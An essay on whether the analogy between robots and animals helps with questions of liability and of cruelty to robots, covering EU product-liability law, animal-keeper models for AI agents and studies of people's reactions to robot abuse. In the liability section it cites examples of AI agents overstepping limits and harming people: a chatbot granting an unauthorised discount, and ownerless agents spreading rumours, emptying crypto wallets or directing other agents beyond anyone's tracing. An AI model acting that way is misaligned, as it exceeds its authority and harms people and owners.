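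Danaher's most interesting objection is that how much control we may demand over a creature depends on its moral status. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore can't settle who is responsible for robots without first assuming that robots have no moral status. Danaher's example is a bull in whose brain the neuroscientist José Delgado implanted electrodes. Standing in a bullring, Delgado used a radio controller to stop the bull from charging at him. We could require the owners of all domestic animals to install something similar, and Danaher thinks the main reason we don't is that it would be cruel.

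I think the connection is real, but for present robots it works in Johnson and Verdicchio's favour.

If a robot can't suffer, a remote stop button does it no harm, and a court could reasonably find a street robot defective for not having one. We can therefore demand more from the maker of a robot than from the owner of a horse. If some future robot could suffer, its maker might have to use gentler controls. A pedestrian harmed by the robot would presumably still have a claim, just as market traders harmed by a horse have a claim against its owner. Moral status seems to affect which precautions we can demand much more than it affects who pays when those precautions fail.

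### Whether human coders matter

Johnson and Verdicchio's premise that human coders write a robot's software poorly describes robots in 2026. Many now run on learned models, in which a training process adjusts a huge set of numbers until the robot behaves acceptably, and AI writes much of the ordinary code. A robot can therefore do something nobody wrote an instruction for, as the florist's robot did when it left the alley at full speed.

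Johnson and Verdicchio anticipated part of this when they pointed out that machines that learn still depend on people. Balogh adds that a robot can learn only within conditions its programmer set. That may be true, but those conditions can allow a lot of behaviour that the programmer never considered and wouldn't have wanted.

The case for holding makers liable still applies when an AI writes the code. Januschewsky (2026), the author of *Neue Produkthaftung*, is an Austrian communications professional who builds software with the AI tool Claude Code and was about to test an email app with other users. Under the directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or who has someone else design it and markets it under their own name. Someone who sells an app commercially is therefore responsible for it, whether they wrote the code or asked an AI for it. Defects can also come from outside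 the code. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that courts could class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

Johnson and Verdicchio's contrast with animals depends partly on whether a robot's makers wrote every instruction it follows. If they did, building it would be nothing like training a dog. But a developer who rewards a model for good behaviour, without being able to say exactly what it has learned, is doing something more like dog training. Johnson and Verdicchio can still point out that the developer chose the data, decided when the robot was safe enough to sell, and can retrain it afterwards. These are good reasons to make the developer pay for harm the robot does, but they don't show that comparing the developer to a dog trainer is misguided.

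### Product law and the animal model in 2026

The revised directive applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. Robots that were on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive. Member states had to pass their own laws by 9 December, but Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. The revised directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

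The EU has thus taken roughly the route that Johnson and Verdicchio recommend, at least for defective products. But the directive doesn't affect national rules that make people liable on grounds other than a defect, so a country could still make robot owners liable in the way that animal keepers are. A separate EU proposal on liability for AI might have dealt with more of these cases, but the EU withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. Later that month, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. One Green member compared harmful AI to a defective product, an exploding phone charger.

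Lawyers still use the animal model, but now mostly for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting the Animals Act so that the user of an agent counts as its keeper, and is strictly liable if he knew that the agent was dangerous. It acknowledges that a user may have no way of knowing this about an agent that has never misbehaved. The florist could say the same of her robot. The legal scholar Anat Lior avoids this problem by comparing AI to a wild animal instead. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior argues that people who use AI should be liable without fault, like the owner of an escaped tiger, but concedes that this view isn't popular at the moment. Herbosch's *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), by contrast, argues that AI agents are more like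 traditional products than people commonly assume.

The most elaborate recent version of the animal analogy comes from Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). Weinstock sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning roughly how far a responsible party controls them. An airline's chatbot that offers a customer an unauthorised discount is a Pomeranian, since it does little harm and has an obvious owner. A military system is a pitbull. An agent that nobody controls is a fox if it spreads rumours about a programmer and a wolf if it empties people's cryptocurrency wallets. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that lacks the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner.

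The collar is a useful idea, and it probably came more easily to someone thinking about dogs. But Weinstock also says that if a wolf bites you, there is no one to sue, and here the analogy can mislead in the way Johnson and Verdicchio fear. Unlike a wolf, an agent that has lost its owner still had a developer, and if the developer supplied it commercially and it was defective, product liability may give the victim someone to sue. Weinstock's harder case is that of agents creating and directing other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can connect the harm to any person. Tracing the developer might then be as hopeless as tracing the owner.

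## Whether cruelty to robots makes people crueller to one another

Someone who is sure that robots feel nothing might still object to beating one, out of concern for the people around it. Immanuel Kant objected to cruelty to animals on similar grounds. He held that we have duties only to beings that can reason and govern themselves, so a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does not wrong the dog. But Kant thought the man damages his own humane feelings, and that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

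Kate Darling extended this thought to social robots in the paper where she proposed giving them some legal protection. In Selinger's summary, she worries that people will get used to mistreating humanlike robots as these become more advanced and common. The philosopher Tobias Flattery sets out this indirect argument in three steps in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* (2023). He calls robots "sentient-like" if they look and behave as though they can feel.

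1. People who regularly treat sentient-like robots badly become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. We ought not to do things that raise the chance of our treating humans badly.
3. So we ought not to treat sentient-like robots badly.

Flattery thinks the conclusion could justify laws that protect robots for the sake of humans. Property law already forbids you to smash your neighbour's robot. A law based on the indirect argument would also forbid you to smash your own, much as cruelty laws forbid you to beat your own dog.

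Step 2 can't be an absolute rule, because drinking and stressful jobs such as policing probably also make some people treat others worse, and few of us would ban them. Flattery accepts that deciding how much morality to put into law is difficult. So the size of the effect in Step 1 matters, as well as whether it exists.

### The case against the indirect argument

Johnson and Verdicchio doubt that violence to animals makes people violent to one another. They point out that farmers and slaughterhouse workers kill animals for a living and don't go on to attack people.

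These counterexamples are weaker than they look. Step 1 is about likelihood, so individual exceptions don't refute it, just as smokers who never get lung cancer don't refute the claim that smoking makes it more likely. A farmer killing a pig quickly also differs from a boy torturing a cat, although Kant's own example, an owner who shoots a dog too old to work, is close to ordinary farming. Coghlan and colleagues (2019) mention research suggesting that slaughterhouse workers are more aggressive towards people, though they grant that it may not be conclusive.

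Sweeney (2022) makes a better objection in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*. Darling had cited laws in many American states that recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. Sweeney replies that an aggressive person may hurt whatever is within reach. If so, an injured pet is a good warning sign for a social worker, but hurting the pet didn't make the person dangerous, and hitting a robot wouldn't either.

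Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that people know robots don't suffer. Sweeney develops this into a theory she calls fictional dualism, which says that a social robot is a mechanical object plus a fictional character we create in our minds. We may pity the robot, but in the way we pity a character in a film, and people who leave the cinema in tears are often laughing about it minutes later. She also doesn't expect children who watch a parent hit a frozen laptop to conclude that hitting people is fine.

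Sweeney thinks that even practising violence on a robot would be poor preparation for violence against a person. A student who learned self-defence by fighting a robot would find a human opponent entirely different, with warm skin, sweat and blood, and would know that this opponent could be hurt. She suggests that we have more to fear from someone who kills an insect without a thought than from someone who needlessly wrecks a robot.

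### Flattery's defence

Johnson and Verdicchio object that indirect arguments neglect the difference between animals, which suffer, and robots, which don't. Flattery answers that Kant never gave a dog's suffering as the reason for treating it well. Kant accepted that dogs feel pain and still thought we had no direct duties to them. The pain matters in his argument because people perceive it. Someone who learns to ignore flinching in a dog, or in a robot that flinches, may also learn to ignore it in a person.

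Flattery seems to be right about this. The relevant similarity between robots and animals is in outward reactions such as flinching, rather than in feelings, so the analogy suits this question much better than the question of moral status. However, it can't make the claim that cruelty to robots makes people crueller to one another any more certain than the same claim about animals, which is in doubt.

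Flattery answers the objection that people know robots feel nothing by arguing that our moral reactions depend more on what we see than on what we believe. In 2015 the company Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking its robot dog, Spot, whose legs scramble to keep it upright. Many viewers were upset, though nobody thought Spot could suffer.

Sweeney can grant all of this, since she accepts that people react. She and Flattery disagree about what happens to someone who repeatedly overrides the reaction. Flattery thinks it wears away, leaving the person with less of it when dealing with humans. Sweeney thinks people keep their treatment of robots separate from their treatment of humans. Surgeons are a similar case, since they get used to cutting people open and nobody worries that this will make them crueller outside work. But surgeons have an excellent reason to suppress their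 reaction, unlike someone who kicks a robot for fun.

Sweeney and Flattery both look to violent video games for evidence. Sweeney cites research in which adolescents who play video games, including the most violent ones, tend to have better mental health and closer families. Flattery cites a 2020 American Psychological Association resolution that associates violent games with more aggression and less empathy, but he acknowledges that other research finds no such link. He adds that no ethics board would approve an experiment to see whether gamers assault people, so it isn't surprising that nobody has shown that they do.

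Flattery thinks cruelty to animals is a closer comparison than gaming because robots, like animals, have bodies. He concedes that the research hasn't established that cruelty to animals causes violence to people. But he argues that even when a lack of empathy explains both, hurting animals probably entrenches that lack of empathy. This is plausible, but it needs evidence.

Mark Coeckelbergh makes an argument that doesn't depend on such evidence. He argues that we should give a robot indirect moral standing if other people would regard someone who mistreated it as a bad person. This makes the wrong depend on onlookers' opinions, which are a poor basis for a law. Sweeney notes that many people find heavy tattooing distasteful, and we rightly don't ban it. Coeckelbergh's argument about attachment is stronger. If a care robot comforts a patient, you shouldn't hit it, because the patient cares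 about it. That seems correct, but it applies equally to a child's teddy bear, and it gives no reason to protect a robot that nobody is fond of.

Coghlan and colleagues defend a cautious version of the causal claim. In *Abusing a robot won't hurt it* (2019), their summary for a general audience in The Conversation, they ask readers to imagine a robot that struggles, tries to flee and appeals to bystanders for help. They think such a robot might prompt pity or cruelty in a way that a fictional character doesn't. They expect young children to be the most affected and suggest that animals may be at greater risk than people because the law protects animals so little.

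### Evidence that people feel for robots

Darling became interested in the subject when her own Pleo, a robot baby dinosaur, dangled in the air. In Built In's *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, an extract from her book, she recalls finding its apparent distress agonizing, although she knew exactly what its makers had programmed it to do. She later ran workshops in which groups played with Pleos for about forty-five minutes. After a break, she told them to punish the robots, which they were reluctant to do. She then told them to destroy the robots, and everyone refused. These were not controlled experiments, as Flattery says, and people may have various reasons for not smashing an appealing toy in front of strangers.

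The October 2025 study *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* was more systematic. It randomly assigned 201 people, recruited online, to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person breaks the legs of a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot until it falls over. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a robot made by Unitree. Participants rated their own anger and guilt, while software used their webcams to count brief angry expressions.

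| Average response | Spider-like robot | Two-legged robot | Unitree robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Self-reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Angry expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

People reported more anger over the two-legged and Unitree robots than over the spider. The guilt results are less clear because the difference between the Unitree robot and the spider could easily be due to chance. The videos also showed different kinds of abuse, so the robots' bodies may not fully explain the different reactions. The study describes the Unitree robot as fully humanoid in one place and as four-legged and animal-like in another, so it is hard to say which feature people were responding to.

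Several participants predicted that the cruelty would carry over. One thought that cruelty to a robot could "spill over elsewhere", and another wrote that "we should not train people to depersonalize". Others thought that someone who wants to mistreat a robot probably wants to mistreat people too. On that view, the abuse reveals a bad character but needn't make it worse. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, also showed 201 people the abuse of these three kinds of robot, and found that the two ways of thinking go with different moral outlooks. Less progressive participants tended to judge the abuser's character, while more progressive ones tended to think about future consequences.

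People's sympathy for robots has limits. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* describes how Bartneck and colleagues repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a "student" increasingly strong electric shocks for making mistakes. With a robot as the student, every participant gave the maximum shock of 450 volts. Abuse is also common outside the laboratory. According to *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018), researchers have found that verbal abuse makes up between 10% and more than 40% of what people say to artificial agents.

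Harming a robot also seems to have two opposing effects on how people view it. In two experiments, *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024) found that people credited a robot with more capacity for pain when someone harmed it on purpose, which raised their ratings of its overall capacity for experience. But the harm also directly lowered those ratings by a similar amount. These results can't be fully explained by saying that people know robots feel nothing, or that seeing abuse makes them forget it.

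None of this is evidence for Step 1. If anything, the refusals in Darling's workshops suggest that many people wouldn't mistreat a robot often enough to form a habit. The people who would may have been unkind to begin with.

### Evidence of carry-over to people

In 2023 Flattery knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly. The 2018 work on verbal abuse found, according to its title, that people who are ruder to robots tend to be more antisocial. Flattery would predict this, but so would Sweeney, since an antisocial person might be rude to everyone and everything. Sweeney cites a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues in which the conversational habits children practised with artificial agents did not appear to carry over to their conversations with people.

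To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers have to randomly assign people to treat a machine well or badly, then observe how they treat a human. This experiment is easier to run with robots than with animals, because nobody could ethically assign volunteers to beat dogs.

*How Human is AI?* (2026) reports an experiment of roughly this kind with ChatGPT. Some participants blamed the chatbot for performing poorly, while others encouraged it to feel proud. All then wrote an email, without AI help, to an imagined subordinate who had admitted skipping a required test before a product launch. Those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion in the email, averaging 2.21 against 1.38 for those who had praised it (p = .032). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for email length.

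This result is evidence for carry-over, which Sweeney's theory doesn't obviously predict, but it doesn't establish Kant's claim. The study compared blame with praise, so blaming the chatbot may have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them gentler. Both tasks also involved responding to poor work, so people may just have kept the tone they started with. Kant was worried about a lasting change of character, and a bad mood during one email doesn't show that. ChatGPT also lacks the feature Flattery thinks matters most, a body that can flinch.

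Other experiments use economic games. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025) distinguishes two ways dealing with a bot could affect how we treat the next person. Behaviour might carry over, so that an uncooperative exchange with a bot leads to an uncooperative exchange with a human. Or any dealings with a bot, even friendly ones, might reduce empathy. To tell these apart, the researchers had people interact cooperatively or uncooperatively with either a bot or a human, then paired them with a new human partner.

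A law against abusing robots might help if only bad treatment carries over to how people treat one another. If all contact with robots reduces empathy, neither such a law nor being polite to robots would help.

The same work describes earlier experiments in which an algorithm divided money unfairly, and people who had dealt with it were then less willing to punish an unfair human. The indirect argument is about the reverse case, in which people treat the machine badly. In an experiment closer to Flattery's Step 1, some people would repeatedly hit a robot that cries out, and others would hit the same robot with its cries switched off. After several weeks of this, the experimenters would compare how the two groups treat strangers. If the groups didn't differ, the appearance of suffering would probably not be the cause of any increase in cruelty.

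Danaher expects that good evidence will be hard to get. *Are robots like animals?* points out that research on violent media has produced weak effects and long disputes, partly because violence has many causes and researchers have agendas. Danaher agrees with Johnson and Verdicchio that the animal analogy is probably superfluous here, because whether cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people has to be settled with evidence about robots. The analogy does seem unnecessary as proof, though it gave researchers a reason to study the question.

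### Restricting how companies design robots

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that even if evidence showed that cruelty to robots makes people crueller to one another, we wouldn't have to give robots rights. We could restrict what people do to humanoid robots, or restrict the robots' design so that they don't look too human or show signs of suffering. We can't solve the problem through design with dogs, because they really suffer, whatever they look like.

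Flattery comes close to this position, even though he defends the indirect argument against almost every objection. He notes that the argument is meant to protect humans, and that we ourselves create the risk to them by building sentient-like robots. It would be odd to create that risk and then pass laws to manage it if we could avoid creating it. He therefore proposes that, other things being equal, designers should make robots seem as little like feeling creatures as possible, a principle he calls "Minimize Sentient Appearance." He allows exceptions, such as when a lifelike robot can provide health care that would not otherwise be feasible.

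Flattery's principle is stricter than the British one that Johnson and Verdicchio cite, under which designers should keep a robot's machine nature visible. A clear panel showing the circuits might satisfy the British principle, but it wouldn't satisfy Flattery's, because people who can see the circuits may still wince when the robot whimpers.

Danaher agrees that design could reduce carry-over, but he doubts that it can stop people from anthropomorphising. He argues that people tend to see a mind in anything that acts by itself, and acting by itself is more or less what makes something a robot. He also doubts that regulation will stop engineers who want to build humanlike machines. Flattery accepts that people have treated robot vacuum cleaners, and even rocks, as pets, but his principle is about reactions people can't help rather than affection they choose to give.

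The October 2025 results partly support each of them. Some participants felt sad for the spider-like robot and called their reaction irrational, so a mechanical appearance doesn't remove sympathy altogether. But average anger was more than a point lower for the spider than for the other two robots, which suggests design matters considerably.

Contrary to Flattery's recommendation, *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* advises designers to give robots more humanlike features in places where abuse is likely, such as schools and public spaces, because people feel more protective of humanlike robots. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) found that people offered more emotional support to chatbots that had a human identity or expressed emotions, which is some evidence that such features make people kinder to machines.

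The two recommendations conflict because humanlike features might make people abuse robots less often but increase the effect of each act of abuse on the person who commits it. The total harm depends on both, and nobody has measured the trade-off. If abusing robots turns out to have a negligible effect on how people treat one another, the main reason for Flattery's principle disappears, and making robots more humanlike would at least prevent some damage to robots.

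Designers may be able to make robots lifelike without having them simulate pain. Sweeney worries that rights for robots would hold back useful machines such as PARO, a robot baby seal that keeps dementia patients company. A ban on all animal-like designs could do the same. A narrower rule against simulated pain would take little away from patients, because PARO could presumably respond to stroking without also crying out when someone hits it.

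Such a rule would have to change if robots ever became able to suffer. Danaher imagines genetic engineers producing an animal that shows no outward sign of suffering, and asks whether cruelty to it would be acceptable. It wouldn't be if the animal still suffered, but the suffering would be much harder to detect. A law requiring robots to show no pain would create the same difficulty.
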